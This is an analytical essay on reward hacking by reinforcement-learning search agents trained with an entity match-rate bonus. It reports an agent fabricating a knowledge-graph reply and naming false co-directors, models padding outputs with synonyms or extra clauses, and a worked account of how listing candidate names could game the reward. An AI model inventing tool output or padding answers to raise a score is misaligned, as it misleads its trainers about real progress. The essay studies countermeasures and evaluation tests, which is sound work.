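KG-R1, the agent in *Efficient and Transferable Agentic Knowledge Graph RAG via Reinforcement Learning* (2025), answers questions by querying a database of entities and relations. Part of its reward depends on whether any correct entity appears in what it retrieves. When trained with PPO instead of GRPO, it began to write the database's replies itself. Asked who directed *Inception*, it sent a proper query and then invented a reply that listed Christopher Nolan, Barack Obama, Elon Musk, Albert Einstein and Michael Jordan. Its answer credited the last four as co-directors. The PPO agent answered 59.6% and 35.7% of the questions correctly on two datasets, compared with 82.8% and 65.3%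 for the GRPO agent.

The researchers attribute the fabrication to the reward for text in the expected format. A longer list of names is also more likely to include a correct one, though they don't test whether this mattered. They report invented replies only under PPO, but their main system also gave extra names in one sample answer. Asked which film written by Mike Jefferies starred Nick Cannon, the agent listed four films, one of them correct.

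In *AffectGPT-RL*, Lian, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a model to name the emotions of people in video clips. The model learned to write long strings of emotion words, even though its reward was an F1 score, which should discourage long lists because wrong words lower precision. The scoring program merges synonyms before calculating the score, so "happy" and "joyful" count as one prediction. Extra synonyms therefore carry no penalty, and each additional word might match a label.

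*CoRe* (Wen, Yang and colleagues, 2026; unrelated to the similarly named study of BrowseComp-Plus) trained a model to rewrite users' queries for a video search engine, using the engine's own relevance scores as the reward. The relevance scorer slightly favoured texts that shared more words with the videos users clicked on, so the model began to add clauses that named several things the user might have meant. The reward kept improving as this got worse. The researchers noticed only because they were also tracking the length of the rewrites and how often they hit the length limit.

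### What exact matching permits

Wrong names don't lower the match rate, so an agent can list many candidates without penalty. A hundred names might take only 500 of the 32,000 tokens that Zhao's agents could use.

An agent that guesses still has to write the right string, which is easy when a clue leaves few possibilities. For example, only a handful of medals fit the description of a high honour from a British geographical society, and an agent could name them all from memory. It would be much less likely to guess the name of an obscure village.

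Copying names from search results is easier still. The match excludes tool output, but an agent that copied every name in its results into its next thought would still get credit for any reference entities among them.

How much an agent stands to gain depends on how often it answers correctly. If $p$ is its chance of a correct answer and $\hat{\gamma}$ its normalised match rate when it fails, the expected E-GRPO reward is

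$$p + (1-p)\,\alpha\,\hat{\gamma}.$$

When $\alpha = 0.3$, an agent with 5% accuracy and a normalised rate of 0.2 expects a reward of $0.05 + 0.95 \times 0.06 = 0.107$. If it raises the rate to 1 by listing names, it expects $0.05 + 0.95 \times 0.3 = 0.335$. To gain as much by answering better, it would have to raise its accuracy from 5% to about 29%. The table repeats the calculation for more accurate agents.

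| Chance of a correct answer | Expected reward, rate of 0.2 | Expected reward, rate of 1 | Accuracy that earns the same with a rate of 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.107 | 0.335 | 29% |
| 20% | 0.248 | 0.440 | 40% |
| 50% | 0.530 | 0.650 | 63% |
| 80% | 0.812 | 0.860 | 85% |

The temptation is therefore greatest on hard questions, which are also the ones for which partial credit is meant to be most useful.

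These figures hold the other rollouts in the group fixed, and they understate the pressure to raise the match rate when every rollout fails. If each of eight rollouts has a 5% chance of success, all eight fail about 66% of the time. In those groups, their rewards differ only by match rate, however small $\alpha$ is.

Listing also harms rollouts that earned their credit fairly, because it raises the group's average. In the invented group below, all four answers are wrong and the reference list has ten entities. The third rollout first names none of them, then lists enough candidates to cover all ten.

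| | Rollout 1 | Rollout 2 | Rollout 3 | Rollout 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entities named, no listing | 8 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Advantage | +1.51 | +0.30 | −0.90 | −0.90 |
| Entities named, rollout 3 lists candidates | 8 | 4 | 10 | 0 |
| Advantage | +0.65 | −0.39 | +1.17 | −1.43 |

The trainer now reinforces the list most strongly, and it discourages the second rollout, which it would otherwise have reinforced slightly.

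If the agent eventually lists candidates in every rollout, all the failures score 1 and the bonus no longer distinguishes between them. But the agent would probably keep listing candidates, because any rollout without a list would score below the others.

### Whether agents do this

No published study appears to report agents listing names under exact matching. Zhao and colleagues argue that exact matching is harder to exploit than a judge, because the agent has to give the name itself.

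That answers the kind of padding they observed, but it is a weaker answer to listing many entities, because the list can contain the reference entity's name. Their experiment with spelling variants and paraphrases gave an agent more strings it could match, and they mention no hacking there either.

Their training results are reassuring but inconclusive. The E-GRPO agent named more entities with fewer tool calls than the GRPO agent, which could result from either better searching or guessing. Its accuracy also rose, which guessing alone wouldn't explain. The researchers don't report how many names the agents wrote or how long their thoughts became. Their runs lasted 120 steps or fewer, so an agent had limited time to learn to raise the rate by guessing. The thoughts they print from the E-GRPO agent contain no long lists, but they come from a single rollout.

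### When extra reward leaves the best policy unchanged

A policy is an agent's way of choosing what to write next, and the best policy is the one with the highest expected reward. *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999) gives a condition under which a trainer can add reward without changing which policy is best.

The trainer assigns a number $\Phi(s)$, called a potential, to every state $s$. For a search agent, the state is all the text so far. Whenever the agent moves from state $s$ to state $s'$, it receives the extra reward

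$$F(s, s') = \delta\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s),$$

where $\delta$ is a discount on later rewards. For a rollout that ends after a limited number of steps, $\delta$ can be 1. The extra rewards then cancel in pairs, and what remains is the final potential minus the starting one:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} F(s_t, s_{t+1}) = \Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0).$$

If the potential is zero at the end of every rollout, all attempts at a question receive the same total extra reward, so the extra reward can't change their ranking or the best policy.

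Ng and colleagues also prove that the condition is necessary in general: any change that violates it, other than rescaling the original reward, can make a worse policy score best in some task. They trace some well-known failures of added rewards to bonuses that violated the condition. In a particular task, other changes may also be harmless, and *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) gives the full set of harmless changes.

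The entity bonus does not meet the condition. Suppose the potential is 0.3 times the share of the list that the agent has named. With three entities, each new name adds 0.1 to the reward. To meet the condition, the agent would have to lose all of that reward when it answers, but under E-GRPO it keeps the bonus if the answer is wrong and gets no bonus for names if the answer is right.

This can reverse the order of two policies. Suppose one policy answers 10% of questions correctly and has a normalised match rate of 0.2 on the rest, while another answers 5% correctly and has a rate of 1 on the rest. The first has the higher average outcome reward (0.10 against 0.05), but the second has the higher average reward under E-GRPO (0.335 against 0.154). A policy that answered every question correctly would still rank first under both rewards, since no wrong answer gets more than 0.3, but search agents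 are far from that accuracy on hard questions.

A trainer could follow the rule by adding 0.1 to the reward for each new name and subtracting the total at the final answer. But when the whole rollout gets a single reward, as in GRPO, the additions and the subtraction cancel out, and a near-miss again scores the same as a complete failure.

The scheme makes sense only if the trainer credits individual steps and counts all later rewards when it judges each one. A thought that lists every candidate would then gain 0.3 at once and lose 0.3 at the end. If the trainer counted only each step's immediate reward, listing every candidate would again be rewarded. Ng and colleagues give methods for building potentials out of subgoals, and the entities in a chain could serve as subgoals. Their guarantee concerns the best possible policy, so it is weak evidence about the policy a short training run will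 produce.

### Correlation before and after training

The other relevant theory is Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart and usually stated as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure".

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw et al., 2024) defines reward hacking more exactly. The definition starts from a base policy, which is how the agent behaves before anyone optimises the measure. A correlated proxy is a reward that rises and falls with the true reward while the agent follows the base policy. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for such a proxy earns less true reward than the base policy did.

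Their example is a system that controls cars in traffic. When people drive normally, higher average speeds go with shorter commutes, so speed is a reasonable proxy for commute time. But a policy trained to maximise average speed did worse on the true reward than typical human drivers.

The match rate meets the first part of this description, since correct rollouts usually named more of the entities than failed ones in Zhao's analysis. But those rollouts came from WebSailor-7B, which wasn't trained to name entities. It presumably wrote most names because it had come across them and they seemed important. An agent trained on the rate is also rewarded for writing the names themselves, so the correlation measured before training may not hold for it.

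Zhao's training method also has nothing to keep the agent close to its original behaviour. GRPO normally includes a penalty for drifting from the starting model. Zhao and colleagues removed it from all their runs, following an earlier method, and loosened another limit on updates to encourage exploration. Restoring the penalty would make it harder for the agent to pick up a new habit such as listing, but also to learn a better way of searching.

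The published results don't show that E-GRPO causes reward hacking as Laidlaw defines it, if accuracy is the true reward. In Zhao's tests, the E-GRPO agents had higher average accuracy than the same models before reinforcement learning. In Zhang's comparison with a 128,000-token limit, the 30B agent's accuracy on BrowseComp fell two points after E-GRPO. Ordinary GRPO lowered it almost as much, so the entity bonus probably wasn't the main cause.

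The definition doesn't cover every way the rate could fail as a measure. An agent might fill its thoughts with candidate names while answering as accurately as before, and a high match rate would then no longer mean that it had found anything.

### Countermeasures and their costs

The obvious remedy is to penalize wrong names. *WebLeaper* (2025) does this with an F-score for tasks that may require dozens of entities, because an agent could otherwise do well by retrieving many irrelevant ones.

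F1 suits tasks that ask for a set of entities, where every extra item is a mistake. It is too harsh for an agent's thoughts, as the F1 of 0.6 for the successful Weyprecht rollout showed. The emotion model also shows that F1 can fail if the program merges variants before counting them, because an agent could then try several spellings of a name without penalty.

A length penalty is less strict because it can allow some extra names. Lian's team tried three, each of which multiplies the reward by a factor when the number of words the model writes, $n$, exceeds the number of true labels, $m$. The middle column gives this factor for six words and three labels.

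| Penalty | Multiplier for six words and three labels | Score on the emotion test |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 68.39 |
| $1/(n-m+1)$ | 0.25 | 67.60 |
| $m/n$ | 0.50 | 67.79 |
| $\log m/\log n$ | 0.61 | 68.05 |

All three penalties stopped the long strings. They lowered the score by 0.3 to 0.8 points, a small part of the gain from reinforcement learning, since the model scored 62.52 without it. The strictest penalty also caused what Lian and colleagues call reward degradation during training, so they recommend the other two. The logarithmic version is flawed for short lists because, when there is only one label, $\log m$ is zero and any longer answer gets no reward.

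For the match rate, a trainer could allow three distinct names per listed entity and shrink the bonus in proportion beyond that. With three entities, the allowance would be nine names. The successful Weyprecht agent wrote seven, so a rollout like it would keep its full bonus. An agent that listed a hundred names would keep only 9% of its bonus, or 0.027 instead of 0.3. But a legitimate search of 40 tool calls might need far more than nine names, so the allowance should depend on how many names the agent wrote before training. To count names, the trainer would also need a program that recognises any name, not just the listed entities.

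Even a weak length penalty can shorten outputs. Wen and colleagues multiplied their reward by a factor that fell slightly once a rewrite passed 25 tokens, and by a further 0.98 if it was cut off at the 30-token limit. Together, these reduced the reward for a cut-off rewrite by only about 3%. Yet when they trained two models on the same week of data, 82% of rewrites hit the limit without the penalty and 38% with it. The average length fell from 27.6 to 22.9 tokens, and the reward measures improved slightly. A small penalty could have a similar effect under GRPO, since even a slight difference in reward can decide which rollout it favours.

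Another approach is to reward what the agent's searches return instead of what it writes. *QREF* (2026) trains a separate model to improve an agent's search queries. For each step, the training data lists the entities the agent should find on the web. The reward depends on whether the original and improved queries retrieve each entity, so naming an entity in the agent's thoughts doesn't raise the reward.

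This stops an agent from earning credit by listing names in its thoughts, but an agent can again earn credit for a name that it retrieved and overlooked. A trainer could count a name only if a tool returned it before the agent wrote it, as the graph-distance score does for thoughts. But that rule would deny credit for correct names from memory, and it wouldn't stop an agent from copying whole pages of results. The program would also have to record which text came from a tool, or an agent could invent its own results, as KG-R1 did.

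Zhang's solution is to give partial credit only for correct answers, so a failed rollout can't earn anything by listing names. This also removes the credit for near-misses, which was the reason for using the match rate.

Whichever rule a trainer chooses, the reward alone may not show that an agent has found a way around it. Wen's team retrained their model every week and released a new version only if its rewards had improved and four other measures, including length, had stayed within set limits. Over five months they rejected four of 20 versions, three of them because of the other measures. The trainer of a search agent could sensibly track the number of distinct names per rollout and the length of the agent's thoughts, as long as neither is part of the reward.

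## Testing and reporting the measure

The most direct way to test the entity match rate is to have people grade the reasoning in an agent's wrong answers and compare their grades with the rate. No published study appears to have done this.

### Grading failed rollouts by hand

The sample could be two failed rollouts from each of 100 questions, one that names at least two thirds of the listed entities and one that names at most a third. Since both come from the same question, differences in question difficulty or in the entity list can't explain the result.

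Graders should see the question, the agent's thoughts and the tool output, but not the list of reference entities or the match rate, because a highlighted name makes the reasoning around it look better. They should also judge, before seeing the correct answer, whether each conclusion follows from what the agent had read, because hindsight can make a reasonable decision look like a mistake.

"Mostly sound" needs a definition. It could mean that the agent pursued the question as asked and drew at most one conclusion that its evidence didn't support. How far the agent got should be graded separately, because one early misreading can keep a careful agent from naming most of the reference entities.

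At least two people should grade each rollout. When Shao and colleagues labelled search rollouts, three experts worked independently through three rounds, and the researchers dropped or merged any label with agreement below 0.5, which left eight of the original twelve. Single search steps are especially hard to grade in a failed rollout. As *Enhancing LLM-based Search Agents via Contribution Weighted Group Relative Policy Optimization* points out, a query that looks redundant may be a check on ambiguous evidence, and a search can return nothing because the collection lacks the document. Grading the whole rollout is therefore better, and graders should be able to answer "can't tell".

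Suppose the graders reach these verdicts on the 200 wrong answers:

| | Mostly sound | Not sound | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| High match rate | 60 | 40 | 100 |
| Low match rate | 20 | 80 | 100 |

A high rate then means a 60% chance that the reasoning was mostly sound. Someone who treats every high-rate failure as a near-miss and dismisses every low-rate failure will misjudge 40% of the first group and 20% of the second. The 40-point gap between the groups in how often the reasoning was mostly sound has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 28 to 52 points, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance. With only 20 rollouts in each row, the interval would run from about 12 to 68 points.

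The sample has equal numbers of failures with high and low match rates, but real failures probably don't split evenly. If only one failure in five has a high rate and the same percentages hold, the reasoning is mostly sound in 28% of all failures (0.2 × 60% + 0.8 × 20%). More than half of these (16 of the 28 points) would have a low rate.

For training, the order within each pair matters more. If the two grades in a pair are unrelated, then only the high-rate rollout is sound in about 48 of the 100 pairs, and only the low-rate rollout is sound in about 8. In the other 44, both rollouts get the same grade, but a reward based on the rate would still be higher for the high-rate one.

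The rate fails this test if the two rows have similar shares of sound reasoning. It also fails if something simpler, such as the length of the rollout, predicts the grades equally well. Even a real gap between the rows can be too small for some purposes. For instance, if fewer than half of the high-rate failures had sound reasoning, calling them near-misses would usually be wrong.

### Continuing failed rollouts from the middle

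If a high entity match rate marks real progress, an agent should succeed more often when it resumes from a point with a high rate than from a point with a low one. Researchers have used such continuations for several years to study credit assignment, or which steps of a rollout deserve credit for the result.

*Math-Shepherd* (2023) defines the quality of a step in a mathematical solution as its potential to lead to the correct answer. To estimate this, a program gives a model the solution up to step $t$, has it finish the solution several times and counts the correct answers. As *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision* (2024) writes it, the estimate is

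$$c_t = \frac{\text{correct continuations from step } t}{\text{all continuations from step } t}.$$

In *VinePPO*, Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024) used the change in this share from one step to the next to train models on mathematics. They found that most steps hardly changed the chance of success. The method suits language models because a program can return to any earlier point by feeding back the text up to that point.

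The closest work on search agents is *Targeting Pivotal Decisions for Credit Assignment in Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (Jung, Ramesh and colleagues, 2026). A judge model compares a successful rollout with failed ones and picks out a segment of up to four turns that may explain the different outcomes. The program then runs eight continuations from just before the segment and eight from just after it. If the continuations from after the segment succeed more often, the trainer gives the segment extra credit.

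As a control, the researchers also picked segments at random. On a set of search questions, success rose after 19.5% of the random segments, compared with 58.5% to 72.4% of those the various judges picked, although the random segments were longer on average. Some of these rises will be luck. If the agent succeeds 5% of the time whether it continues from before or after a segment, eight continuations from each point will still show a rise in about 24% of cases.

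Jung and colleagues tested only segments of successful rollouts, so their results don't show whether progress in failed rollouts can be measured this way. To test the match rate, an evaluator could do the following:

1. For each question, find two failed rollouts whose match rates differ after the same number of steps, counting only the names written up to then.
2. Cut both at that step, before either has given its answer.
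3. Run eight continuations from each, with the same remaining allowance of tokens and tool calls.
4. Compare the average success rates over all the questions.

With 100 questions, this takes 1,600 partial rollouts, about 4% of the number Zhao and colleagues used in one training run. If the agent searches the live web, both sets should run at about the same time, because pages and search results change.

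The result counts against the match rate if continuations from high-rate points succeed no more often than those from low-rate points. The failed rollout on the explorer Karl Weyprecht shows how this could happen. Its match rate rose from 0 to 2/3 between the second and fourth thoughts, but the agent had settled on the wrong man by the third. Continuations from the second thought might well succeed more often than those from the fourth.

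An evaluator can also test single entities by measuring success before and after the agent finds one, with random segments of the same length as a control. The segment has to begin before the search that returned the name. Otherwise, the name is already in the text that every continuation starts from, and finding it will seem to make no difference.

Eight continuations are too few to precisely estimate an agent's chance of success from any single point. An agent with a 10% chance of success on each continuation will fail all eight about 43% of the time. *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* (2026) therefore recommends treating the result as a count, such as one success in eight, rather than as an exact 12.5% chance of success.

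Continuations also can't replace the graders, because they measure how likely this agent is to succeed from a given point, not whether the step was correct. The model that finishes the solution makes mistakes of its own, as *SCAN* (2025) explains, and it can also recover from a bad step. In *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) trained models to find the first mistake in a mathematical solution. The models scored an average F1 of 40.1 with labels from continuations, 46.5 with labels from a judge model and 56.5 with labels from people, even though the human-labelled set was less than a third as large.

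There is some indirect evidence that partial progress in search is worth continuing from. Han and colleagues resumed their agent's best incomplete rollouts from the last search that found new evidence. The full method averaged 22.0% exactly correct answers, compared with 20.0% for a version trained without this step. That is a small difference for two training runs, and they didn't compare continuations from points with more and less evidence.

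### Negative controls

A negative control is a version of the test in which the measure should detect no effect. If it detects one anyway, that much of the ordinary result has another cause.

The padding test checks whether guessed names can raise the match rate. The evaluator gives a language model only the question and asks for twenty names that are likely to come up in solving it, then adds them as an extra thought to each low-rate rollout and recalculates the rate. Any increase comes from the guesses, since the rest of the reasoning is unchanged. If many of these rollouts now count as high-rate, the rate can't distinguish finding an entity from guessing it on those questions. The test also shows which entities are easy to guess, so the evaluator can remove them from the reference lists.

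The swapped-list test scores each rollout against the list for a different question. The rate should be close to zero. If it isn't, the lists contain names that turn up everywhere, such as large cities. A harder version swaps lists between questions on similar subjects, such as two polar explorers. The evaluator should then check whether the swapped rates are also higher for the rollouts that graders considered sound. If they are, part of the original result probably comes from how much the agent writes.

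**Equal length.** Compare high-rate and low-rate failures whose thoughts have about the same number of words. The 200 graded rollouts might, for example, divide like this:

| | High rate | Low rate |
|---|---|---|
| Long rollouts judged sound | 60 of 75 | 20 of 25 |
| Short rollouts judged sound | 0 of 25 | 0 of 75 |

The totals are the same as before, but 80% of the long rollouts are sound whether their rate is high or low, and none of the short ones are, so the rate adds no information beyond length. Real results will be less extreme, but if the gap in soundness between high-rate and low-rate rollouts shrinks a lot when their lengths are equal, the rate may mostly reflect length.

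Controls are just as useful when the rate is part of a training reward. *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (2026) tested agents trained with an additional prediction task. They scored 69.3% with the correct targets, 76.0% with shuffled targets and 73.4% with random words as targets. With extra training passes but no prediction task, they scored 48.9%. The extra task helped, but the content of the targets evidently didn't matter.

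For the match rate, the equivalent test shuffles the rates among each question's failed rollouts before calculating rewards. This keeps the total partial credit the same, whereas swapping lists would reduce most of it to zero. Huang and colleagues similarly shuffled credit between searches. Besides the evidence coverage described earlier, they tested credit for searches whose results contained the final answer. With this type of credit, the agent's average F1 was 53.5. Shuffling the credit lowered the score to 50.4, slightly below the 51.25 of the agent trained only on its answers, so the benefit did depend on crediting the right search.

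### Testing again after training

Training on the match rate can change why an agent writes names, so the hand-grading test needs a new sample of failures from the trained agent. Any training can change how an agent writes, so the test should preferably also include a sample of failures from an agent trained only on its answers.

In the earlier example, 20% of failures had a high match rate before training, and 28% of all failures had mostly sound reasoning. Suppose that after training, half of the failures have a high rate. If the reasoning is still mostly sound in 60% of high-rate failures and 20% of the others, it should now be mostly sound in 40% of all failures (0.5 × 60% + 0.5 × 20%). If graders still find only 28%, the agent is naming more entities without reasoning any better.

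In *Search-G1*, Cheng, Ma and colleagues (2026) built repeated testing into their training method. Their reward depends partly on whether the agent needed to search and whether its answer relied on what it found. To measure reliance, they delete the retrieved text, leave the agent's reasoning in place and check whether its answer changes. Doing this for every rollout would take a lot of compute, so they fit a predictor that estimates the result from the agent's internal activity. The predictor can become outdated as the agent learns, so they periodically repeat the deletions on the latest version of the agent and refit the predictor.

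The measure used by Huang and colleagues seems to have kept its meaning. When evidence coverage was equal, the agent trained with credit for useful searches didn't answer consistently better than the one trained only on outcomes. The researchers conclude that the agent given search credit had mainly become better at finding evidence, not at using it, though the comparison doesn't match the two agents question by question.

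Match rate and accuracy rose together in Zhao's training runs, but this can't replace such a retest, because rising averages don't show whether a high match rate still identifies the wrong answers with better reasoning.

### What to report

A match rate is hard to interpret unless readers know the choices behind it. The table lists what a report should state and how the original study handled each point.

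| What to state | Zhao and colleagues |
|---|---|
| Source of the list | Entities recorded when a program generated the question |
| Exclusions from the list | No general rule for the answer or for names in the question |
| Text searched | Thoughts only |
| Matching rule | The full name, word for word, with variants tested separately |
| Normalisation | Division by the highest rate in the group |
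| Rollouts per question | Eight |
| Accuracy beside the rate | Both, in charts of the training run |
| Spread across seeds | None, with one trained agent per setting |

A report should state its exclusions clearly, as Xu and colleagues do when they specify that entities already named in the question never count towards the reward. It should also give the typical length of the lists and the method of averaging over questions.

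The spread across seeds has to be measured across separately trained agents. Jung and colleagues report only repeated tests of one agent. A report should also state what the researchers predicted beforehand. Jayadas and colleagues acknowledge that they hadn't registered in advance that the exact-match reward would do worst, and that a pilot with a smaller model had pointed to a different reward.

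### Suitable and unsuitable uses

The rate works well for deciding which failures to read first. In the worked example, someone looking for near-misses would find 60 in every 100 high-rate failures, compared with 28 in every 100 picked at random. A wrong pick wastes only the time it takes to read one rollout, so even a moderately reliable measure is worth using.

An evaluator can also use the match rate to find gaps in retrieval by checking individual entities across many rollouts. If an entity never appears in the agent's thoughts or the tool output, the agent may be writing poor queries, or the search engine may not cover the subject. Both uses work even if the rate doesn't measure reasoning.

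To rank two agents, an evaluator should compare their raw match rates, their accuracy and the number of names each writes on the same questions. The evaluator should also grade both agents' failures, because a high match rate may come from sound reasoning in one agent and guessing in the other. If agent A has the higher rate but graders find agent B's failures better reasoned, the evaluator should rank B higher.

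To claim that an agent reasons better, an evaluator needs the hand-graded comparison, repeated after any training on the entity match rate. Without it, the evaluator can report only that the agent named more of the listed entities.
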